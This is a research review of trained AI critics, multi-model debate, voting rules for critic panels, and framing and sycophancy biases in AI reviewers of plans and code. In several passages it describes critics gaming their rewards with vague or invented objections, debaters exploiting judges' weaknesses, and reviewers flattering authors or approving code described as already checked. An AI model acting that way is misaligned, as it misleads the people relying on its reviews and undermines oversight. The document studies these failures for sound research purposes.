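These are the results on difficult programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as author. All figures are percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Pass after revision | Fixed | Broken |
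|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, three rounds | 15.2 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning substantially improved the critic, raising it to the level of an untrained critic that could see the test results. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced a critic whose feedback fixed more programs than the untrained critic's but also broke more. After feedback from the critic trained with reinforcement learning, the author broke 0.9% of all programs. Only 7.9% worked to begin with, so this was about one working program in nine. Such breakage would matter much more with an author whose first drafts usually work.

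Xie and colleagues also report that the critic became better at judging programs. Its F1 score rose from 34% to 45% on failed programs and from 88% to 93% on passing ones. These labels are probably swapped. If the scores cover the same programs, of which only about 8% passed, a critic with an F1 of 93% on the passing ones would have misjudged very few of the failed ones, and its F1 on those would be far above 45%. The average of the two scores, which rose from 61% to 69%, is the same either way.

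### Too cautious or too aggressive

Small differences in how a reward counts revisions can produce opposite kinds of critic. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three versions with a small model on school mathematics problems:

| First answer | Revision | Reward for a correct revision | Reward for the change | Extra reward for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
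| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it protected correct answers but did little to fix wrong ones. The third made it aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more correct ones. Each reward improved the critic's judgment of one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worsened its judgment of the other.

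The similarity of the first two rewards isn't surprising, because the second subtracts the first answer's score. That score is the same for every critique of the answer, so both rewards rank the critiques in the same order. The third subtracts only 0.2 for spoiling a right answer but adds 1 for fixing a wrong one. Suppose an objection repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 40% of right ones. Under the first two rewards, objecting raises the expected reward only if the answer has less than a 43% chance of being right. Under the third, that threshold rises to 79%.

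Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded only correct verdicts. In the second, they also rewarded correct revisions and penalized the critic for drifting from its first-stage version. For a seven-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.0% on familiar kinds of task and 5.7% on unfamiliar ones. *RefCritic* (2025) combines the same two rewards and also finds supervised fine-tuning insufficient by itself.

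A vague objection that would fit almost any plan can also earn this kind of reward, because revising gives the author a second try. Comparing critiques of the same draft reduces this problem, since a precise objection should lead to a better revision more often than a vague one. *ProCrit* (2026), on detecting sarcasm, gives no reward for feedback that brings no visible improvement, to discourage generic comments. A generic comment would still earn a reward if the second try happened to be better by luck.

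### Training a model to correct itself

Rewarding self-correction creates another shortcut. A model can learn to give a better first answer and then leave it unchanged, which improves the final score without any criticism.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports this effect after supervised fine-tuning. Before the training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt and 41.4% after a request to correct any error. The request was another leading prompt, since it suggested that there might be an error. The model changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of the problems and wrong answers to right ones on 4.6%. One fine-tuned version scored 55.0% on both attempts and changed no answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

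SCoRe first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's behaviour. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. After training, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first, and the share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell to 1.4%. *ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific questions and rewards the change between the first answer and the answer after criticism.

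Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of wrong answers made it better at correcting answers from its earlier version but worse at correcting the ones it now produced. A critic of plans might have the same problem if its training examples come from an older planner.

### A second model that checks the flaws

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic of mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which no program can check directly. Experts graded a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the critic was rewarded more the closer its grade was to theirs. As with *SWE-Critix*, the critic could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right grade even if it invented the flaws.

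Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the critic's reports too, and trained a second model on those ratings. This meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. Apart from a check of the format, the critic's reward became:

reward = (1 − |critic's grade − expert's grade|) · quality of the report

A critic that gives a proof the correct grade for imaginary reasons now receives a reward close to 0. The average quality score of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed equally accurate. However, these quality scores come from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so they could overstate the improvement. The meta-verifier also checks only the flaws that the critic reports, so a missed flaw lowers the reward only if it makes the grade wrong.

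The trained critic then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one reply, that model had tended to call its work correct even when the critic easily found flaws. The reward therefore gave 76% of the weight to the proof and 24% to the accuracy of the model's self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the model correctly describes the flaws and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. Expert graders found that the resulting model, using many rounds of writing and checking, completely solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates and solved the other with minor errors.

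In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help. It ran the critic many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check the objections. If no run produced a confirmed flaw, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. The method fails when every run misses a flaw, because the next critic is then trained to accept the flawed proof.

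### Critics trained on plans and actions

The closest test of a trained plan critic is *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its result. The team collected about 28,000 proposals and ran them all, which is expensive but provides a label for each one. A proposal that brings no improvement has missed its goal, so it counts as a flawed plan.

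The critic reads neutral summaries of the current program and the proposed one. It must compare them on a fixed list of criteria for the task before it gives a verdict of better, equal or worse. It was first trained to imitate critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the correct verdict. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

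The published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to roughly estimate the two kinds of error. These scores imply that at least 58% of the 1,500 test proposals were improvements, and the last three columns are calculated using exactly 58%.

| Critic | Correct verdicts (three options) | Flawed proposals caught | Good proposals rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6% | 48% | 41% | 0.07 |
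| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a general reward model | 58.1% | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, untrained | 36.4% | 55% | 54% | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained | 60.7% | 36% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, trained | 63.3% | 48% | 17% | 0.31 |

A critic that called every proposal an improvement would have scored at least 58%, which is almost exactly what DeepSeek-GRM did. The best trained critic scored 63.3%, at most about five points above that baseline. But training raised its J from almost zero to about 0.31, mainly because it rejected fewer good proposals. It still missed about half of the flawed ones.

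The comparison is unfair to Gemini, because about two-thirds of the test consisted of proposals whose outcome Gemini had failed to predict in eight attempts on a finer, five-option scale. For about a quarter of the proposals, Bai and colleagues had to show Gemini the correct outcome before it would write a matching critique. The model trained on these critiques may therefore have learned some explanations that only sound right.

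The list of criteria mattered once reinforcement learning began. After imitation training, the critic with the list scored 55.6%, about the same as the 54.6% for a free-form critic without it. During reinforcement learning, the critic with the list rose to 60.7% while the free-form critic fell to 40.3%. The free-form critic's analyses had become shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts, which a reward based only on the verdict does not prevent.

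Bai and colleagues then used the critics to choose which ideas an agent should test. Gemini proposed 16 ideas at a time, the critic reviewed each one 16 times, and the agent ran only the favourite. These are the average scores on 20 tasks that had played no part in the critics' training:

| Who chooses the idea | Score |
|---|---|
| No critic | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained / trained | 32.5 / 34.2 |
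| Qwen 3.5 35B, untrained / trained | 32.7 / 34.2 |

Untrained critics added about two points, and training added another 1.5 to 1.7. The biggest improvement that Bai and colleagues highlight is from 18.0 to 32.6 on language-model tasks, but almost none of it came from training, since the untrained 9B critic reached 32.5.

Bai and colleagues also tried to keep training the critic while the agent worked, using each new result. Reinforcement learning helped inconsistently. They suggest that as the program gets better, fewer changes improve it, so the critic can be right more and more often just by predicting failure. That kind of accuracy doesn't help the agent choose what to try next.

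Other critics judge single actions. In *CAST* (2026), a trained critic accepts or rejects each tool call before it runs and sends its objections back to the agent for revision. *CAST* then trains the agent on the successful runs, after which the agent can work with or without the critic. *GAIA* (2026), unrelated to the assistant benchmark of the same name, trains a critic on correct and incorrect actions on a computer screen and uses it to choose among several proposed actions.

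*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compared critics' judgments of screen actions with experts' judgments on 200 steps. A critic that judged steps in advance agreed with the experts about 89% of the time, and one that also saw the result agreed about 91% of the time. The experts who judged in advance decided only whether a step seemed reasonable, so the small difference doesn't show that judging in advance is nearly as good as judging with the result. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends checking after the action because an earlier check depends on a predicted screen, but that advice suits only actions that the agent can undo.

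### Plans that nobody can check

All of these training methods need a way to determine whether a criticism was right. Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to new material. CriticGPT found problems outside code, Xie and colleagues' critic helped the stronger GPT-4o as well as the model it had trained with, and Bai and colleagues' critics helped on new tasks. But in the last two cases, a test or an experiment could still determine whether the answer was right, and Xi and colleagues' gains were more than a third smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

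Mathematical proofs are closer to ordinary plans, because only a reader can judge them. But experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and the proof contains everything they need to judge it. Whether a business plan or an experiment design is sound often depends on facts outside the text and on how much risk is acceptable. A better test of transfer would compare a critic trained on mathematics and code with the same model without that training, measuring missed flaws and false alarms on prose plans with known flaws. None of the results above comes from such a test.

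When a critique can't be checked exactly, a judge can compare two revised answers, and training can reward the critique that led to the better one. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses this method and lists its imprecise estimates of a critique's value as a limitation. The critic also learns to miss the flaws that the judge misses. For example, a judge that overlooks the deletion in step 5 of the migration plan will reward whichever critique led to the tidier plan.

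Records of real outcomes would be a better source. A company could label its past migrations by what happened, as Bai and colleagues did with experiments, but it would have far fewer than 28,000. Most would have gone well, and disasters would be the rarest examples. With so few failures, a critic rewarded only for correct verdicts could score very well by approving every plan.

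## Do several models arguing find more flaws than one?

A team can have several existing critics argue instead of training a better one. Researchers call two different methods "debate". Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the first in 2023. Several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a vote usually decides the result. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the second in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model.

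The shop could have five models discuss its phone-number migration script and vote on it, or it could have one model attack the script and another defend it while the owner decides.

### Debating compared with voting

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of models logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. Each model proposed a full solution. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, and the models could revise their solutions after each discussion. The team's answer was right on 17% of the four-character puzzles before the debate and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the score rose from 3% to 36%.

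These gains are large, but the discussion also let every model review every character a second time, and a supervising model such as GPT-5 settled ties in the final vote. The scores therefore don't show how much the arguments contributed.

In the individual records, models rarely broke with a wrong majority. A model that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time when it started in a wrong majority, and GPT-5 mini did so 30.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. These corrections raised the final score more than any other kind of change. The debaters were mostly small, cheap models, and the weakest were the most likely to follow the group.

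Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debating from the effect of voting. Across seven sets of questions, majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that people usually credit to debate. Their mathematical model suggests why. If b(t) is a model's belief in the correct answer after round t, then

expected value of b(t + 1), given b(t) = b(t)

During debate, a model's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that one round may raise or lower it, but on average it does not change. Choi and colleagues improved debate by biasing the models' revisions towards correct answers, so this result applies only to debate without such guidance.

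### Debating compared with revising alone

Debate gives each model a chance to revise its answer, so a fair comparison should also let models revise without debating. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) made this comparison using ten copies of one small model over three rounds. In the debate, each copy read shortened reasoning from the other nine before revising. In one control, each copy saw only its own previous answer, and in another, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three versions ended with a vote.

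| Questions | Model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Science and logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Science and logic | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
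| Science and logic | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never beat a single model revising its own answer, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate more than doubled Qwen's mathematics score compared with a single unrevised answer, but revising alone raised it at least as much.

The vote also missed correct answers. At the end of Ministral's mathematics debates, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer 53% of the time, but the vote selected it only 21% of the time. Copies with a correct answer abandoned it in 70% of cases after reading the other copies' responses.

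These models have only seven or eight billion parameters. On the mathematics problems, they could write at most 350 tokens per turn and read about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning. Larger models that can write and read longer arguments might benefit more.

One test with a larger, though older, model found no such benefit. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

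When the copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers, so counting every change during a debate as conformity would greatly overstate the influence of peers. Of the answers they kept when reconsidering alone, the copies switched 29% to a peer's answer after seeing what their peers had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

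Debate improved the group's majority vote no more than solitary reconsideration did. The vote was right on 76.2% of all questions at first and on 77.35% after either process, but the full debate used 57% more tokens. Models differed widely in how often they changed their answers when they reconsidered alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

### When only one model is right

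When several critics review a plan, only one may notice a flaw. Hao and colleagues tested a similar situation by showing GPT-4o four peer answers and controlling how many were correct. One correct peer had little influence against three wrong ones. GPT-4o answered correctly 14.0% of the time in that case, compared with 5.6% when no peer was right. Its accuracy rose to 61.2% with two correct peers and 89.2% with three.

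When models debate, a lone dissenter is right often enough to matter. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The models ended up split two to one on 686, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or about one in four. The dissenter was usually wrong, but always siding with the majority would have discarded those 175 correct answers.

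He and colleagues also asked a language model to read the debates and decide when to overrule the majority, but its decisions did more harm than good. A small statistical program did better. It based its decisions on how the models had argued, such as whether the dissenter had held its position and offered new evidence. Its helpful reversals outnumbered its harmful ones by about four to one. This result is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the program's threshold separately for each set of questions to get the largest gain.

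An exam answer is a poor stand-in for an objection to a plan, because an answer like "C" gives the other models little to examine. If a critic objects that "step 5 deletes the originals that step 6 needs", they know which steps to check. A lone critic with a specific objection may therefore be more persuasive than a lone peer with an answer, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Two sides and a judge

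The second kind of debate relies on specific objections. Suppose the model defending the migration earns a reward if the shop's owner approves it, and its opponent earns one if the owner rejects it. This gives the opponent a reason to find the worst flaw and describe it clearly. The owner then only has to check whether step 5 deletes something step 6 needs, which is much easier than examining the whole plan without a hint. The defender can reply, but it can't truthfully say that the originals survive step 5. Irving and colleagues' proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

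This argument fails when the judge can't settle the dispute. If the opponent and defender disagree about whether another program reads the old column every night, an owner who can't look at that program has to guess which is right. The argument also fails when the opponent misses the flaw, or when the defence is persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate. Rewarding the opponent only for rejections also gives it an incentive to attack sound plans.

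Early experiments showed that the benefit of debate depends on what the judge can see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and it helped more when the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, without hiding any information. Debate then did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly. Its advantage over "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, was also smaller. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit in experiments with hidden texts may come from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping it check a claim.

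An owner who can read the whole migration script is closer to the situation in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Elasky and colleagues studied the same situation with newer models. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its solution. A critic using the same strong model could then agree or disagree, so it didn't have to invent an objection to a correct solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

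The gains below are over consultancy, in percentage points of the judge's average F1 score on correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
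| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three rows, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong solutions. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's arguments instead of checking them.

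Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, removing the rebuttals changed the judge's verdict in only 1% to 6% of cases. For plan review, this suggests asking one independent critic for one critique and having the judge verify it. But five pairings are too few to establish when this works, and Elasky and colleagues tested it only on problems with a definite answer.

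### Human judges and panels of judges

The results for human judges are more encouraging than those for models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose the correct claim 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Consultancy made no significant difference. But with two claims to choose from, 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing.

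Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which was not a significant change, and that of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy much less than it could improve people's.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges should confer after reading a debate. Among people who voted without conferring, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Conferring added nothing to what people had learned from the debate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

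Conferring had a different effect when the panel combined different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and conferring raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed judges were also given different personal backgrounds in their prompts, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. In both kinds of panel, the researchers told the judges what to believe about the topic, which may have made some of them unusually unlikely to change their answers.

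Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained the debaters to win, so both tested the debate format but not the effect of rewarding debaters for exposing flaws. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that did train debaters. In one, the training raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback did. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

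### How many of five critics should have to object?

Suppose five critics review a plan separately. Each catches 40% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their verdicts are independent. The chance that at least one of them objects is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

where p is the chance that a single critic objects. This gives 92% for flawed plans (p = 0.4) and 41% for sound ones (p = 0.1). If the program requires three objections, it catches only 32% of flawed plans and wrongly stops about 1% of sound ones.

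If 100 of 1,000 plans were flawed, stopping every plan that any critic objected to would stop 92 flawed plans and 369 sound ones. Requiring a majority to object would stop 32 flawed plans and about eight sound ones. Majority voting therefore works badly when most critics miss most flaws, because the critic that flagged the deletion in step 5 is outvoted.

Shared blind spots change these figures. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for votes that are correlated. Some flaws are easy for every critic to catch and others are hard for all of them, so the chance q of an objection varies from plan to plan:

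q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

The average of q is still p, and ρ is the correlation between two critics' verdicts. The critics are independent at ρ = 0, and as ρ approaches 1, either all of them object or none do.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was 0.56 among the most accurate models, which made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The next table applies both correlations to the five critics. Each cell shows the share of flawed plans caught, followed by the share of sound plans stopped.

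| How the critics' verdicts are related | Any objection | At least two | A majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92% / 41% | 66% / 8% | 32% / 1% |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 81% / 30% | 58% / 13% | 36% / 5% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 62% / 19% | 49% / 13% | 39% / 9% |
| They catch the same flaws, but their false alarms are independent | 40% / 41% | 40% / 8% | 40% / 1% |

As the correlation rises, extra critics add less and the choice of rule matters less. In the last row, they add only false alarms, so acting on any objection stops sound plans as often as flawed ones. A majority rule is best there because it filters out the false alarms without losing any flaws.

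A team therefore needs to know how its critics' errors overlap before it chooses a rule, and it can measure the overlap on plans with known flaws. Mixing different kinds of critics should also help. Of the combinations tested in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models together with openly available ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority vote.

Results from real panels also favour a lower threshold than a majority when the critics are lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Rejecting an output after four objections caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, but the panel missed more than two-thirds of the invalid outputs even then.

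The size of the majority also helps predict whether a panel is right. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), panels of models wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close and 7.5% when it wasn't. They approved 53.6% of faulty programs in close votes and 39.1% in the others. A close vote is a good reason to run a test or ask a person, but a clear majority for approval is still weak evidence that a program works.

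### Checking an objection instead of counting votes

Checking an objection is often easier than finding the flaw. Suppose someone checks every objection from the five independent critics, upholding 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones. After checking, each critic effectively has 36% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. If the checking mistakes are also independent, acting on any upheld objection catches 89% of flawed plans and stops 10% of sound ones. This is far better than any voting rule in the table, but it requires checking every objection.

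*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system built on a similar idea. Three reviewers judge a code change without seeing each other's reviews, and each must cite evidence. A fourth model reads the reviews and, if they disagree, must prefer the position with concrete evidence about the code, so one reviewer can outweigh the other two.

Even unanimous reviewers can be wrong if none of them runs a test. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a campaign in which ten reviewing agents all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security hole. Another agent compiled the library, tested it and found that the hole didn't exist. In another case, the agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in a different library that later proved to be a real vulnerability. The paper is one researcher's field report without a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur.

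Better instructions for a single critic may also help more than adding critics. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes, each containing a bug that people had found before or after accepting the change. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. Prompting one agent to explore more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so the effort needed to act on the extra comments is unknown.

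Combining a model with human reviewers helped much more. The people who reviewed the changes had missed half of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, working alone, described 64.2% of those missed bugs in its first five comments.

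## Does a critic judge a plan differently when it knows who wrote it or what the author believes?

A request for review usually contains more than the plan. The person who wrote the phone-number migration might add, "I'm the shop's senior database engineer. This script has passed our security checks, and I'm really happy with it." The author's standing, the claim of earlier checks, and the author's opinion of the plan could each affect the critic's first verdict, though none of them changes what step 5 does to the customers' numbers.

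### The author's opinion of the plan

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a person's approval at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for it by asking five AI assistants to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants received a neutral request, then the same request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, dislike it, have written it, or not have written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the neutral feedback. The feedback tended to be more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

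Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini. They ran it with no special instructions and with a prompt that told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement. These are the shares of comparisons, leaving out ties, in which the added sentence made the feedback more positive:

| Sentence added | No special instructions | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
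| "I really like" the text | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

A sentence with no effect would score about 50%, so the accuracy prompt removed about two-thirds of the shift towards praise for texts the user liked, but only a tenth of the shift towards harshness for texts the user disliked. A critic told to be accurate may still review a sound plan too harshly if the user voices doubts about it.

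The bias doesn't seem to have weakened since the early tests. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), the corresponding figures for an open model, Starling-LM, were 70% for poems the user liked and 7% for those the user disliked. Larger current models may do better than GPT-5.4-mini. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, in Anthropic's own sycophancy audit. But that audit covers excessive praise, agreement and apology in general, so it doesn't replace a test of feedback on a user's work.

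The percentages in the table also measure how often the feedback shifted, not by how much. A critic that lists the same errors but adds a compliment counts as more positive. Naveed and Fain also had 198 people revise two short emails using the model's feedback. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words per email, compared with nine for the ordinary version, but there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. A short complaint about headphones gives a critic few chances to miss something serious, so this result is only slightly reassuring about how a critic would review a plan that deletes data.

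### A plan described as safe or already checked

For missed flaws, the best evidence comes from security reviews of code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same code with different introductions. The main test used 435 vulnerable pieces of C or C++ code and a sound counterpart of each. Some introductions changed how the request described the task or its consequences. The table shows the average change in recall compared with a neutral request:

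| What the request said | Change in recall |
|---|---|
| Correctly identifying safe code prevents delays | −25.4 points |
| Missing a vulnerability can cause serious damage | −0.2 points |
| Verify that the code follows security guidelines | −3.5 points |
| Identify violations of security guidelines | +16.1 points |

The warning about damage probably had no effect because a security reviewer already expects missed vulnerabilities to be harmful. A reminder that false alarms cause delays gave the models a new reason to approve.

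An earlier verdict also influenced most of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate fell 12 points when it was told an automated analysis had marked the code safe, but only two points when it was told the code had passed its pre-merge checks. GPT-5.2's rate instead fell nine points when it was told the code was vulnerable. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that assurances of security make automated reviewers less likely to detect vulnerabilities.

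Shahriar and colleagues measured each cue's effect as the gap in recall between reassuring and alarming wording, divided by the model's recall with the neutral request. The effect averaged 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's standing.

False alarms rose and fell with recall by almost exactly the same number of points, so J barely changed. The wording therefore made the critics stricter or more lenient, but no better at telling vulnerable code from sound code. If 100 of 1,000 plans were flawed, critics asked to look for violations would catch about 16 more flawed plans and wrongly reject about 145 more sound ones.

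However, these critics could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code to begin with. Half of the code was vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of their objections were to vulnerable code, which is close to what random objections would achieve. The researchers had also limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a misleading introduction would make a critic less accurate if it could usually tell good code from bad.

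An earlier verdict shifted recall by about 17 points on average for vulnerabilities that required following the program's state from one step to another, compared with 10 points for those with a recognisable pattern. The deletion in step 5 is closer to the first type, because it is a flaw only because of what step 6 needs.

### The author's standing

Shahriar and colleagues also attributed the same code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The five open models caught an average of 18 points more vulnerabilities when the code was attributed to the junior developer. The gap grew to 24 points when the descriptions covered the author's record of writing efficient code, which has little to do with security.

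The three commercial models were much steadier, with gaps of less than five points in either direction. GPT-5.2 was slightly more likely to flag code under the security expert's name. It flagged nine vulnerable pieces only under that name, but it identified the real vulnerability in two of them and was partly right about two more. Claude's average hardly changed, because it caught 12 vulnerabilities only under the junior's name and 15 only under the expert's. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing biases that cancel out, but changes in both directions could also be ordinary variation between runs.

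Studies of scientific peer review appear to disagree about whether an author's standing affects a model's judgement. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini assess ten published papers under invented authors placed at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities. A less prestigious affiliation reduced the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the share of rejection recommendations from 6.7% to 7.2%, although Howell and colleagues call the rejection results fragile. They cite two other audits, one of economics papers and one of machine-learning papers, in which models also favoured elite institutions.

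Alharbi (2026) concluded in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* that author identity had no effect on two open models reviewing 165 conference submissions. But the average scores are very similar to Howell and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5-VL gave 7.44 to papers from prestigious institutions and 7.38 to papers from obscure ones (a 0.8% difference), and Pixtral-Large gave 7.13 and 7.08 (0.7%).

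Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how to describe a very small effect. Howell and colleagues collected more than 80,000 responses to each question, enough to detect a difference of less than 1%. Alharbi's whole study has 9,900 reviews. The comparison is rough because Alharbi invented the obscure institutions, while Howell and colleagues used real ones.

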